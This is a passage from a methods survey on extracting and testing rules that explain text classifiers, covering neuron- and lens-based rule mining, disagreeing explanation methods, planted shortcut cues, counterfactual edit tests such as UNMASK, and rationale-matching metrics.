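Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, start from the inside of the classifier. Theirs was DistilBERT, a six-layer language model with 66 million parameters, trained to label tweets as anger, joy, optimism or sadness. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron produces one number per text. For every neuron and every label they looked for the threshold t that best separates the label's texts from the rest, as measured by

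$$\mathrm{purity}(t) = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : z(x) \ge t\}|}{|X_c|} + \frac{|\{x \in X_{\neg c} : z(x) < t\}|}{|X_{\neg c}|}$$

Here z(x) is the neuron's activation on text x, X_c contains the texts with label c, and X_¬c contains all others. If a neuron reaches its threshold on 90% of the sad tweets and on 20% of the others, its purity is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. A neuron that responds equally often to both groups has a purity of 1. The average purity of the selected neurons rose from about 1.1 in the first layer to 1.8 in the last.

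The program keeps the 15 purest neurons for each label and records which of them reach their thresholds on each text. It turns each distinct pattern into an AND-clause, such as "neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off", and joins the clauses with OR. A decision-tree learner then shortens the resulting rule. For sadness, the last layer's rule had 38 clauses with about five conditions each.

At this point the rules refer to numbered neurons, which mean nothing to a linguist. To connect the rules to language, Geng and colleagues mask one word of a tweet at a time. If masking a word switches off a neuron that a rule requires, they count the word as a cause and describe it by the first template in a fixed list that fits. The templates include "at end" (the last 20% of the sentence), "after subject" and "after verb" (both within six words).

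In the first layer, the top rule for sadness depended on *the*, *i* and *of* near the end of the sentence. In the last layer, it depended on *sad*, *lost* and *depression*. These words seem to be what a linguist would hope for, but *sad* appears with four different templates: at the end, after the verb, after the subject and at the start. Geng and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers mainly detect whether an indicative word appears anywhere in the tweet.

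The templates are less grammatical than their names suggest. In "The ending made me sad", "sad" is at the end, after the subject and after the verb, and it gets the label "at end" only because that template comes earlier in the list. A word labelled "after verb" may or may not be the verb's object or complement. The procedure also masks words without moving them, so it shows that "sad" matters to the neuron but gives much weaker evidence that its position does.

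Some of the descriptions are based on very little evidence. The only cause listed for the purest neuron in the fifth layer, which indicates joy, was "today" at the start of a sentence. This came from a single tweet in which masking the word switched the neuron off.

Used as a classifier, the rule set from the last layer labelled 80.58% of tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for DistilBERT. Similar accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity, because the two would disagree on almost 39% of all tweets if they made their errors on entirely different ones.

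### J-Miner: variables with names

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses variables that are named with words from the start, so there is no need to translate numbered neurons into words. The main test used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, fine-tuned separately for each task. Six tasks had two labels: spam in text messages, sentiment of tweets, formality, film reviews from IMDB, toxicity and sarcasm.

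A language model represents each position in a text by a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The model normally converts only the last layer's numbers into scores for the words in its vocabulary. The Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, converts an earlier layer's numbers into word scores, using an estimate of how changes at that layer affect the last one on average. J-Miner applies the lens to every position in the later layers and takes the three highest-scoring words each time. If *bad* is among them anywhere in the review, the variable *bad* is on.

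This produces hundreds or thousands of candidate variables for a task. J-Miner drops those that are on in fewer than 3% of the texts and ranks the others by their trigger-rate gap

$$\Delta(v) = |\pi_1(v) - \pi_0(v)|$$

where π₁(v) is the share of texts with v on among those that the classifier labelled 1, and π₀(v) is the same share among those it labelled 0. Suppose *bad* is on in 60% of the reviews that the classifier calls negative and 10% of those it calls positive. The gap is 0.5. The rule "if *bad* is on, the review is negative" then reproduces 60% of the negative labels and 90% of the positive ones, an average of 75%. In general the best rule with one variable reaches ½ + ½Δ(v) on this average, which is why the ranking makes sense. It is also close to what NEUROLOGIC does, since a neuron's purity minus 1 is the same kind of gap.

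The program takes the K highest-ranked variables and fits two kinds of rules to the classifier's predictions. A Boolean rule combines at most five conditions with AND and OR, where each condition is that a variable is on or that it is off. A linear scorecard gives every variable a weight and adds up the weights of those that are on:

$$z = b + \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j c_j$$

where c_j is 1 if variable j is on and 0 otherwise, and b is a starting score. The label is 1 if z is above zero. For the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables *amazing*, *bad* and *worse* were all on. *Amazing* added to the score, *bad* and *worse* took more away, and the total of −2.255 meant "negative". The Boolean rule gave the same label because it requires *bad* and *worse* to be off in a positive text.

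Gao and colleagues then froze the variables and the rule g and measured g's fidelity to the classifier f. Fidelity here is the share of held-out texts x for which g(c(x)) = f(x), where c(x) lists the variables' on and off values for x.

### Rule size against fidelity

Scorecards with one variable reproduced 76.7% of the classifiers' labels on average over the six tasks, and those with sixteen variables reproduced 88.8%. Always giving the most common label would have matched between 50% and 57%. The table shows how fidelity (in per cent) grows with the size of the rule.

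| Variables | Mean of six tasks | Spam | Film reviews | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 | 95.0 | 76.0 | 58.3 |
| 2 | 81.1 | 96.7 | 79.0 | 63.7 |
| 4 | 85.0 | 98.0 | 81.7 | 69.5 |
| 8 | 87.1 | 98.3 | 86.3 | 71.8 |
| 16 | 88.8 | 98.3 | 89.5 | 75.0 |
| 32 | 89.9 | 98.7 | 90.2 | 78.7 |
| 64 | 91.3 | 98.7 | 91.8 | 82.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 16 variables, and going from 16 to 64 adds only 2.5 points. The Boolean rules, which have at most five conditions, averaged about 86%, so a linguist who prefers a rule she can read at a glance loses only about three points compared with the 16-variable scorecards. Geng and colleagues found that the top five neurons were often enough for their rules, and that adding more even lowered accuracy in the first two layers.

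The fidelity an extracted rule needs depends on what the investigator wants to tell apart. In the running example, the *not* rule and the negation rule differed on 20 of 1,000 reviews, or 2%. The sixteen-variable rule for film reviews disagrees with its classifier on 10.5% of texts, more than five times that share. So the sixteen-variable rule could be a good summary of the classifier and still not show which of the other two rules the classifier follows.

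Shortcuts tend to show up in a classifier's mistakes. Gao and colleagues collected 281 held-out texts that the classifiers had mislabelled, and the sixteen-variable rules reproduced only 66.2% of these labels. They also refitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifiers' labels, keeping the same variables. Average fidelity fell only from 88.8% to 88.7%, and the refitted rules still reproduced 63.7% of the mistakes. The weights therefore largely reflect how to do the task rather than the peculiarities of one classifier.

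Gao and colleagues also built scorecards in the same way from the words in the text. Scorecards with sixteen words had an average fidelity of 71.7%, compared with 88.8% for those with sixteen internal variables. On the five tasks with enough frequent words for a longer list, scorecards with a single internal variable had higher fidelity (80.4%) than those with 32 words (74.6%). The gap was smallest for spam, where the 32-word scorecard reached 94.0%.

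This is good evidence that a short list of words cannot replace the internal variables. It is weaker evidence about words in general, since the comparison left out phrases and longer vocabularies. The internal variables also have an advantage, because the classifier has already interpreted the text by the time the lens is applied. A variable such as *bad* might be close to the verdict itself. To reduce this problem, J-Miner excludes the names of the labels and the position where the classifier gives its answer. Rules that used only layer 14 also came within 1.8 points of the full version on sentiment, film reviews and toxicity, even though reading the label directly at that layer matched the final answer only 55% to 60% of the time. But *bad* must still be close to "negative", and a linguist learns little from a rule that amounts to classifying a text as negative because the classifier represents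 it as bad.

### Why the variable "bad" is not the word "bad"

On average, only 9.8% of a variable's activations occurred in texts that contained its name. The share was 6.6% for film reviews and 1.5% for toxicity. These figures are overestimates, because the matching program also counted names inside longer words, such as "bad" in "badly". When Gao and colleagues refitted the rules using only the activations without a match, fidelity was almost unchanged at 88.6%. With only the matching activations, it fell to 63.3%.

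The main risk for a linguist using J-Miner is mistaking its variable names for words in the text. The rule "if *bad* is on, the review is negative" mostly applies to reviews that don't contain the word "bad". In the tweet about *Twilight*, the lens gave *amazing* at the word "soooo". An investigator who compares the variable names with an expert list of opinion words is comparing labels that the lens attached to internal states, so a good match doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier uses those words.

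The variables' names also depend on the reading method. Gao and colleagues repeated the procedure on four tasks, once without the lens's correction for later layers and once with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break internal states down into unnamed components. Average fidelity to the classifier's labels was 89.9% with the full lens, 90.8% without the correction and 91.7% with sparse autoencoders. With the full lens, 63 of the 64 selected variables had complete English words as names. Without the correction, only 24 did, and others had names like "erci" and "pekt". The lens therefore made the rules readable but not more faithful.

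Negation causes two more problems. In a Boolean rule, "NOT bad" means that the variable *bad* is off, not that a reviewer wrote "not bad". J-Miner also excludes words that occur in its instructions to the classifier, including "no" and, for sarcasm, also "not". An investigator who found no negation words among the variables might conclude that the classifier ignores negation, when J-Miner had already excluded some of those words.

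Gao and colleagues tested whether the variables are related to the classifier's behaviour. For each text, they took the active variable with the largest weight, deleted the words where the lens had read it, and predicted whether the classifier's score would rise or fall. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random words. On all six tasks, the score moved in the predicted direction more often after the targeted deletions than after the random ones, by an average of 12.45 percentage points.

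In one toxic comment, the lens returned *hate* at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting these two words changed the classifier's label to "non-toxic", while deleting "won" and "best" did not change it. Most cases were less clear. For film reviews, the prediction was right 51% of the time, compared with 39% for random deletions. A deletion also changes several variables at once, as Gao and colleagues point out, so the test is better evidence for a link between the rule and certain words than for the role of any single variable.

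In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a separate small model to predict from the text which variables would be on, and applied the same frozen rules to its predictions. When they also trained it to imitate the classifier's labels, average fidelity rose from 91.1% to 93.3%, but the model predicted the variables less well. Fidelity still rose because the errors happened to push the score towards the right label.

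### What a linguist can read, and where the syntax is

The table compares the methods on the two sentences from the beginning. Its last row describes rules over pairs of grammatically linked words, which are discussed below.

| Method | What a condition refers to | "Funny, not sad" against "sad, not funny" | Easy to misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND-rules | A word occurs, or does not occur, anywhere in the text | Cannot separate them | "¬funny" as "not funny" |
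| DISCO | Certain words occur in a row | Can separate them if "not funny" is frequent enough | A frequent sequence as a grammatical unit |
| NEUROLOGIC | A neuron reaches its threshold; a keyword and a position describe it | Can note which adjective comes last, but not what "not" applies to | "After verb" as a grammatical relation |
| J-Miner | The lens reads a certain word somewhere in the text | Only if a variable itself responds to the difference | The variable "bad" as the word "bad" |
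| Rules over grammatical links | Two words and the relation between them | Can separate them | A parser's error as a fact about the text |

AND-rules and DISCO are the easiest to read, because a linguist can check every condition against the printed text, but they can express little or no grammar. In NEUROLOGIC and J-Miner, a neuron or variable can respond to syntax even if the rule it occurs in cannot express it. For example, a variable *bad* might turn on for "not funny" and "never funny" but stay off for "not a dull minute". The extracted rule would still only be "if *bad* is on, the review is negative", and the negation rule would be part of what determines when *bad* turns on. To find it, the investigator has to study the variable itself by giving the classifier sentences that differ only in what the negation applies to.

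An investigator who wants syntax in the rules can supply it in the input. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) parses sentences according to Universal Dependencies and represents each one as a series of triples, each made up of two words and their grammatical relation. "The jokes are not funny" would contain the triple *funny*, adverbial modifier, *not*. The study trains classifiers on such patterns to recognise five styles of sentence, such as descriptive or introspective. Their success is limited evidence about style, because hand-written rules assigned the styles from the same grammatical annotation. The investigator could still use this representation by parsing the film reviews, recording the classifier's label for each one, and fitting a decision tree to predict the labels from the triples. RuleNN and HEIDL, in which experts work with the learned rules,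 also use grammatical conditions like these.

*Two Kinds of Recall* (2023) describes a drawback of patterns over parsed sentences. These patterns are precise and easy to interpret, but a language has many ways to express the same relation, and each needs its own pattern. A triple that links "not" directly to "funny" misses "never funny" and "I did not find the jokes funny". The expert reference for this task already contains notes on what each negation covers, so it would be better to use them and define the condition as "a negation covers a positive adjective". The fitted rules can then express the negation rule in one condition.

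A program that fits rules to predictions may not select the negation rule, because it chooses whichever condition reproduces the most labels. When two conditions coincide on 98% of the reviews, a few chance disagreements can decide between them. The investigator should therefore keep both the *not* rule and the negation rule as candidates, along with any others with similar fidelity.

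## Confirming that the classifier uses the rule

The *not* rule and the negation rule both reproduce nearly all of the film-review classifier's labels, so the investigator still has to find out which, if either, the classifier uses. More counting won't settle this, because reviewers who write "not" may also write "boring" more often. A classifier that responds only to "boring" will then label reviews with "not" negative more often than other reviews. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for reward models, which score the quality of a language model's responses. If the negative texts in a collection also contain more typos, a reward model that penalises only typos will appear to penalise negativity.

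To separate these possibilities, the investigator needs counterfactual edits, such as removing Spielberg's name from a review. Making good edits for many candidate rules takes work. Programs that explain single predictions by marking the words that mattered are quicker, but different programs often mark different words for the same prediction.

### Explanations that disagree

LIME and Anchors are popular programs of this kind. LIME takes one text, makes 1,000 copies with random words deleted, and records the classifier's output on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, which gives every word a weight. Anchors looks for the smallest set of words that almost guarantees the label. It keeps those words, replaces each of the others with a placeholder half the time, and accepts the set if the label stays the same in at least 95% of cases.

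Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, applied LIME and Anchors to classifiers simple enough that the correct explanation is obvious. One classifier labelled a review positive if it contained "good", and both programs picked out "good". Another labelled a review positive if it contained "good", or if it contained both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave weight to all three, but Anchors returned only "good", because that word alone produces the label. An investigator who saw only the Anchors result might conclude that the classifier ignores "not".

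A third classifier required both "very" and "good". When a review contained "very" four times, Anchors returned both words. When it contained "very" five times, "very" disappeared from the explanation, although the classifier was the same. The reason is that Anchors masks each occurrence separately, so the probability that at least one of m occurrences survives is

$$1 - 0.5^m$$

which is 93.75% for four occurrences and 96.9% for five. With five, "good" alone passes the 95% threshold. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together and does not have this problem.

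Lopardo and Garreau also used classifiers that add up word weights, for which they could calculate each word's exact contribution. They compared the words in each anchor with the same number of most important words, dividing the number of shared words by the number that occurred in either list. Anchors averaged 0.67 on restaurant reviews, but only 0.29 on Yelp reviews and 0.22 on film reviews, and LIME did better. Part of the difference arises because anchors are chosen to be sufficient for a label, while LIME estimates importance, and a word can be sufficient without being among the most important. But users see highlighted words from both programs and may well expect them to match.

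The disagreement is harder to resolve with neural classifiers because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on eight models and found that the methods often disagreed. In the accompanying interviews, 84% of practitioners had encountered this problem in their daily work, and they had no principled way to decide which method to trust.

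### Planting a cue to test the method

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example similar to the *Spielberg* rule. It compares four methods for scoring how much each word in a film-review sentence mattered to BERT's prediction. One method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, two gave it the lowest score, and one put it in the middle. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on famous names could not tell from these results whether it did.

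Their solution was to plant a cue, so that they knew the right answer. They took a dataset and made it 20% larger by adding copies of existing texts with special tokens inserted, and they let those tokens determine the copies' labels. There were three kinds of cue:

- a single token, where one token means "negative" and another means "positive";
- a token in context, which indicates the label only if a further token is also present;
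- an ordered pair, where the same two tokens mean "negative" in one order and "positive" in the other.

They then trained one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original, and tested both on texts that all contained the cue. The classifiers trained with the cue got at least 99.7% right, while those trained without it got 50%, which is chance. Nothing else in these texts could have indicated the correct label, so the classifiers trained with the cue must have used the planted tokens, and a good explanation method should rank those tokens highest. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

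The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, as a range across two sentiment datasets and one dataset of toxic comments. The gradient methods measure how much the output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly. "Length" and "mean" are two ways of combining the gradients for a word's numbers into one score. Integrated gradients averages the gradients over a series of steps from an empty input to the real one.

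| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients (masked baseline) | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME (3,000 copies) | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

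No method was best in every case. Gradient times input was perfect for single tokens in the LSTM but found fewer than 60% of them in BERT. The gradient's length was almost perfect for BERT, while the mean of the same gradients was poor. Minor settings also made a difference. For BERT on toxic comments, LIME found 67% of the single tokens with 100 copies and 98% with 1,000. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the small differences may not mean much, but most of the differences described here are large enough to take seriously.

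An investigator can do the same with the film-review classifier by training a copy on data with a planted cue and choosing the method that finds the cue. However, even a perfect method would only mark words, so for an ordered pair it would mark both words without showing that their order matters. For "The film is sad, not funny", it might mark "not" and "funny" without showing whether the classifier combines them or responds to each separately.

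The planted tokens were also easier to learn than most real cues, because they occurred in many training texts and always indicated the right label. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural cue, actors' names. They inserted one actor's name into positive reviews and another's into negative reviews, in 0.3% of about 25,000 training texts, and trained GPT-2, an older language model, to classify the reviews. It labelled 84% of positive test reviews correctly with their original names, but only 54% when they contained the name from the negative reviews. For negative reviews, the other actor's name reduced accuracy from 70% to 33%. A rare cue can therefore have a large effect. Accuracy fell by 4 points even when a name appeared in only 0.1% of the texts and only 80% of those had the expected label, so a cue need not be fully reliable to affect the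 classifier.

Eshuijs and colleagues also changed the model's internal states. They ran the model on positive reviews with a random name, but replaced activations in an early layer and a few attention heads (components that carry information between word positions) with those from a run with the misleading actor's name. The actor's name itself lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the copied activations alone lowered it by 11.0. When they switched off the heads that responded to names, the average loss from a misleading name shrank from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than 1 point. This is strong evidence for how the model uses the cue, but it comes from one small model and one kind of cue.

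### Finding suspects in the data

A planted cue can test the method, but real cues have to be found first. UNMASK, a search program by Ravuru and Srivastava, finds candidate cues in the training data and then tests whether a classifier depends on them. Their main example is MNLI, a natural language inference dataset.

GPT-4o receives small batches from a sample of 5,000 MNLI items, without the labels, and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. For each pattern, it writes a one-line Python condition that is true or false of any item. One condition is true if the hypothesis contains a word from a list that includes *never*, *no*, *not* and *don't*. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the pattern's description and can send it back for correction. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 172 of the original 625 patterns remained.

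Anyone can apply an executable condition to new texts and get the same answer, but an investigator should read the code as well as the description. For example, one condition for film reviews has the description "'favorite/favorites' with negation context", but its code looks for the letters "no" anywhere in the review, so "know" and "another" also count as negation. The MNLI condition's list of negation words lacks *nobody* and *cannot*, and its code misses "No" with a capital letter.

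The next step is to find out which conditions go with which labels. UNMASK measures this with the odds ratio. Here is an invented example with 1,000 film reviews:

| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "not" | 200 | 100 |
| Does not contain "not" | 300 | 400 |

Among reviews with "not", the odds of a negative label are 200 to 100, or 2. Among the others they are 300 to 400, or 0.75. The odds ratio is

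$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{200/100}{300/400} = \frac{200 \times 400}{100 \times 300} \approx 2.67$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. The ratio does not depend on how common the word is, so a phrase that occurs in ten reviews can have a higher ratio than "not" and still matter little overall.

Rare phrases can also get a high odds ratio by chance. Suppose that half of all reviews are negative and a phrase occurs in five reviews. All five will be negative about one time in 32, even if the phrase is unrelated to the verdict. For any two-by-two table, Fisher's exact test calculates the probability of a table at least as uneven as the observed one if condition and label were independent.

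With 172 conditions and three labels, there are 516 pairs to test. If none of them had a real association, about 26 would still pass at the usual 5% level. UNMASK therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

All pairs up to that rank pass. The procedure is designed to keep the expected share of accidental pairs among those accepted below 5%. It made the test much stricter here, since the largest probability that passed was 0.004.

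UNMASK runs this test on 70% of the items and repeats it on the remaining 30%, because the pairs that look strongest in one sample may do so partly by chance. A pair must be significant and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts. UNMASK then picks ten of the remaining pairs using a score that gives equal weight to the odds ratio, how many of the label's items the cue covers, and how often the cue predicts the label correctly.

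The choice of language model seems to matter little for this part of the search. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, the new model's proposals included nine of the same ten cues. But replication only confirms that a pattern exists in MNLI, since UNMASK has not yet run a classifier at this point.

### Texts that contradict the cue

UNMASK looks at items that contain the cue but have a different correct label. For the *not* rule, these are positive reviews with "not", such as "There is not a dull minute". If the classifier labels 12% of them negative, but only 5% of the positive reviews without "not", it may be relying on the word.

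This is better evidence than the odds ratio, since it concerns the classifier's mistakes. It is still weak, because positive reviews with "not" may be more mixed or harder to understand than other positive reviews. In the MNLI experiment, all ten cues passed the screening for both BERT and RoBERTa, including those that failed the final test.

### Editing the cue away

For the final test, GPT-4o rewrites items so that the cue disappears but the correct label stays the same. The Python condition checks that the cue is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new item without seeing the original label, and UNMASK rejects the edit if the two labels differ. GPT-4o gets several attempts, with feedback on the earlier ones.

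For each accepted edit, UNMASK computes the shift in the classifier's probability for the label that goes with the cue:

$$\Delta p = p(\text{label} \mid \text{edited text}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{original text})$$

If the probability of "negative" is 0.90 for "The jokes are not funny" and 0.65 for "The jokes are never funny", the shift is −0.25. A negative shift means that the cue had been raising the probability of the label. *LIBERTy* (2026) calls such a shift on a single text an individual causal concept effect, and the average over many texts the causal concept effect. The benchmark scores explanations by how well they agree with these effects.

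UNMASK counts a cue as confirmed if the average shift is below −3 points and a paired t-test gives a p-value under 0.01. The t-test compares the average shift with how much the shift varies between pairs. Deletion tests such as J-Miner's also change the text, but they can leave broken sentences unlike those the classifier was trained on, whereas a rewritten text can remain ordinary English.

In the film-review example, changing "not funny" to "never funny" should affect only a classifier that follows the *not* rule. Changing "never funny" to "dull" removes the negation but keeps the review negative, so it should affect only a classifier that follows the negation rule. If neither edit has an effect, the classifier probably uses something else.

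### What the edits revealed

The table lists the ten MNLI cues with their odds ratios, the number of item pairs in the t-test and the average shift. The descriptions follow the code where it differs from the original wording.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Shift (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | confirmed | confirmed |
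| More than half of the shorter sentence's words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all different words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Listed negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | confirmed | confirmed |
| *Never*, *none*, *nothing* or *nowhere* in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | confirmed | confirmed |
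| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | confirmed | confirmed |
| *There*, *is*, *are* or *was* in the premise, *no* or *none* in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | confirmed | no |
| *And*, *but* or *however* in the premise, *never* or *always* in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | confirmed | no |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | confirmed | no |
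| *Always*, *all* or *every* in the premise, *never*, *none* or *no* in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | no | no |

Three training runs of each model gave the same confirmations, nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The strength of a pattern in the data did not reliably predict its effect on the classifier. The three cues about shared words had fairly low odds ratios but the largest shifts. In further support of the confirmations, when Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to rely less on the confirmed cues, its accuracy on HANS, a set of constructed sentences in which shared words are misleading, rose from 52% to 65%.

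Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses the most striking cue, which has an odds ratio of 10.01. It is safer to say only that the test did not confirm it. The cue's average shift of −7.4 points is larger than that of two cues they confirmed for BERT. The cue failed the test mainly because only 27 pairs were available, which gave a t-value of −1.64. With the 421 pairs available for negation words, an effect of the same size relative to its variation would have given a t-value of about −6.5. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting such an effect.

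For sentiment, UNMASK selected ten cues each from SST-2 and IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews. Nearly all were lists of opinion words, such as *superb*, *excellent* and *wonderful*. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test on BERT, and the edits confirmed none of them. The average shifts were −0.3 points on SST-2 and −0.7 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava see this as the correct result, because opinion words are legitimately related to the label.

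The edits had to preserve the verdict, so they could replace "excellent" only with other praise. The small shifts suggest that BERT does not depend on those particular words when the rest of the review expresses the same opinion, but they do not show that it ignores opinion words. The lists also contained no names of actors or directors, so the result does not test the *Spielberg* rule and is compatible with the strong effect of names that Eshuijs and colleagues found.

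UNMASK also confirmed all ten cues that it selected from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Several were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which should not make a comment toxic. But the largest shift, about −67 points for BERT, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are relevant to toxicity. The edit test can show that a classifier uses a cue, but someone still has to judge whether the cue is spurious.

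### How good are the edits?

A shift is trustworthy only to the extent that the edits remove the cue without changing the correct label. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label and 98 removed the cue. The label stayed correct in 49 of 50 CivilComments edits but only 45 of 50 MNLI edits. The five MNLI failures were borderline, such as when GPT-4o softened "never" to "rarely".

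Suppose that 10% of the edits turn a contradiction into a neutral pair, and that the classifier correctly lowers its probability for "contradiction" by 70 points on those pairs. The average shift would then be −7 points even if the classifier did not use the cue, and several of the confirmed shifts are about that size. RoBERTa's results are some evidence against this explanation. It received the same edits as BERT, but its probability moved by less than 3 points for three contradiction cues. RoBERTa is the more accurate model on MNLI, so it should have responded to the changes in meaning too.

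UNMASK also makes it hard to isolate one cue's effect, because it usually removes all the cues in an item together. In one example, the original hypothesis claims that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version says that the temples "cannot" take this form because the style "is unknown". This edit removed four cues. Each cue's shift therefore includes the effects of the others, and Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as an upper limit on the cue's own contribution. The nine confirmed cues also overlap, so they are not nine independent shortcuts. For example, any hypothesis with *no* or *none* also meets the condition for negation words.

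A stricter version of the test, run on CivilComments, removes one cue and keeps the others. For BERT, nine of the ten cues still passed, but interjections no longer did. Investigators who want to attribute an effect to a single structure should use this version wherever the text allows it.

The Nepal example also shows that a condition can differ greatly from the linguistic structure its description suggests. "Cannot" is a negation, but it isn't on UNMASK's list, so the program counts the negation as removed. The shift therefore measures only the effect of certain word forms. UNMASK cannot currently test the negation rule, because its conditions use only basic text operations, not grammatical analysis. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it also misses shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning. For these, the investigator has to write the edits using the expert reference, or ask a linguist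 to write them.

Language models also tend to change things that nobody asked them to change. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it is supposed to rewrite. A comparison between an original text and its rewrite then includes the effect of better spelling. They suggest rewriting twice. For a review with the cue, a language model first removes the cue and then puts it back, and the investigator compares the two rewritten versions:

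$$\Delta p_{\text{double}} = p(\text{label} \mid \text{cue removed}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{cue removed, then restored})$$

Both versions now have corrected spelling, so the effect of the correction cancels out. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased under two conditions. The unwanted changes must not depend on whether the model is adding or removing the property, and their effect on the score must add to the property's own effect without interacting with it. Neither condition is certain to hold. For example, removing "not" may require more rewriting than inserting it. But the procedure takes little effort, and a large difference between the single and double versions would suggest that the edits changed more than the cue.

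Reber and colleagues designed their method for reward models, but Ravuru and Srivastava have not yet used UNMASK to test one. They ran its search on RewardBench2, which has a preferred response and rejected ones for each prompt, but stopped after the replication stage. In the safety part, the combination of a request involving personal information and a refusal had an odds ratio of 161 in favour of the preferred response. In the part called Focus, responses of more than 300 words tended to be rejected, with an odds ratio of 6.39. These are patterns in the data, and the refusals may have been the right answers. To find out whether a reward model penalises length, an investigator would have to give it longer and shorter versions of the same response.

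## Scoring the match between a rule and a linguistic structure

Once the investigator has evidence about which rules the classifier uses, she can measure how closely each rule matches the structure in the expert reference. The right measure depends on what the experts recorded. If they marked words in each text, she compares those words with the ones that affected the classifier's output. If they supplied a structure, she compares the texts that contain it with the texts that meet the rule's condition.

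### When experts marked words

The usual measures for marked words come from a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, compared the words that people marked with those that a model or an explanation method selected. If E is the set of words the expert marked and M is the set the method marked, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap M|}{|M|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap M|}{|E|}$$

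$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \qquad \text{IOU} = \frac{|E \cap M|}{|E \cup M|}$$

If the expert marks "not made a good film" in the sentence "Spielberg has not made a good film", and the method marks "Spielberg", "not" and "good", they share two words. Precision is then 2/3, recall is 2/5, F1 is 0.50 and intersection over union (IOU) is 2/6, or 0.33.

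ERASER applies IOU to spans, which are unbroken stretches of words. It counts a span from the method as a match if its IOU with one of the expert's spans is above 0.5, then computes an F1 score from the matches. In the example, the method marked three spans of one word each. The best of them covers one of the expert's five words, which gives an IOU of 0.2, so the span-based F1 is 0. If the expert had marked only "not" and "good", both the word-based and the span-based F1 would have been 0.80. The instructions given to the expert can therefore change the score a great deal, even when the classifier and the method stay the same.

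The two scores can also rank real models differently. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that selects some words from a film review and then classifies the review from those words alone. When they trained it on human rationales, it scored 0.285 on words and 0.124 on spans. Without this training, it scored higher on words (0.322) but much lower on spans (0.012).

Many explanation methods give every word a score instead of selecting some. For these, ERASER orders the words by score, calculates precision and recall at every cut-off, and takes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Another option is to keep only the k highest-scoring words. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) sets k to the number of words the annotator marked in that text, which makes precision and recall equal.

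Reporting only one of these scores is risky. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a hate-speech classifier, one on the words that most annotators marked and one on the words that at least one annotator marked. The first had an IOU-based F1 of 0.141 and an AUPRC of 0.745. The second had 0.495 and 0.239, so each version was clearly better on one measure. Their word-based F1 scores were nearly the same, at 0.504 and 0.534.

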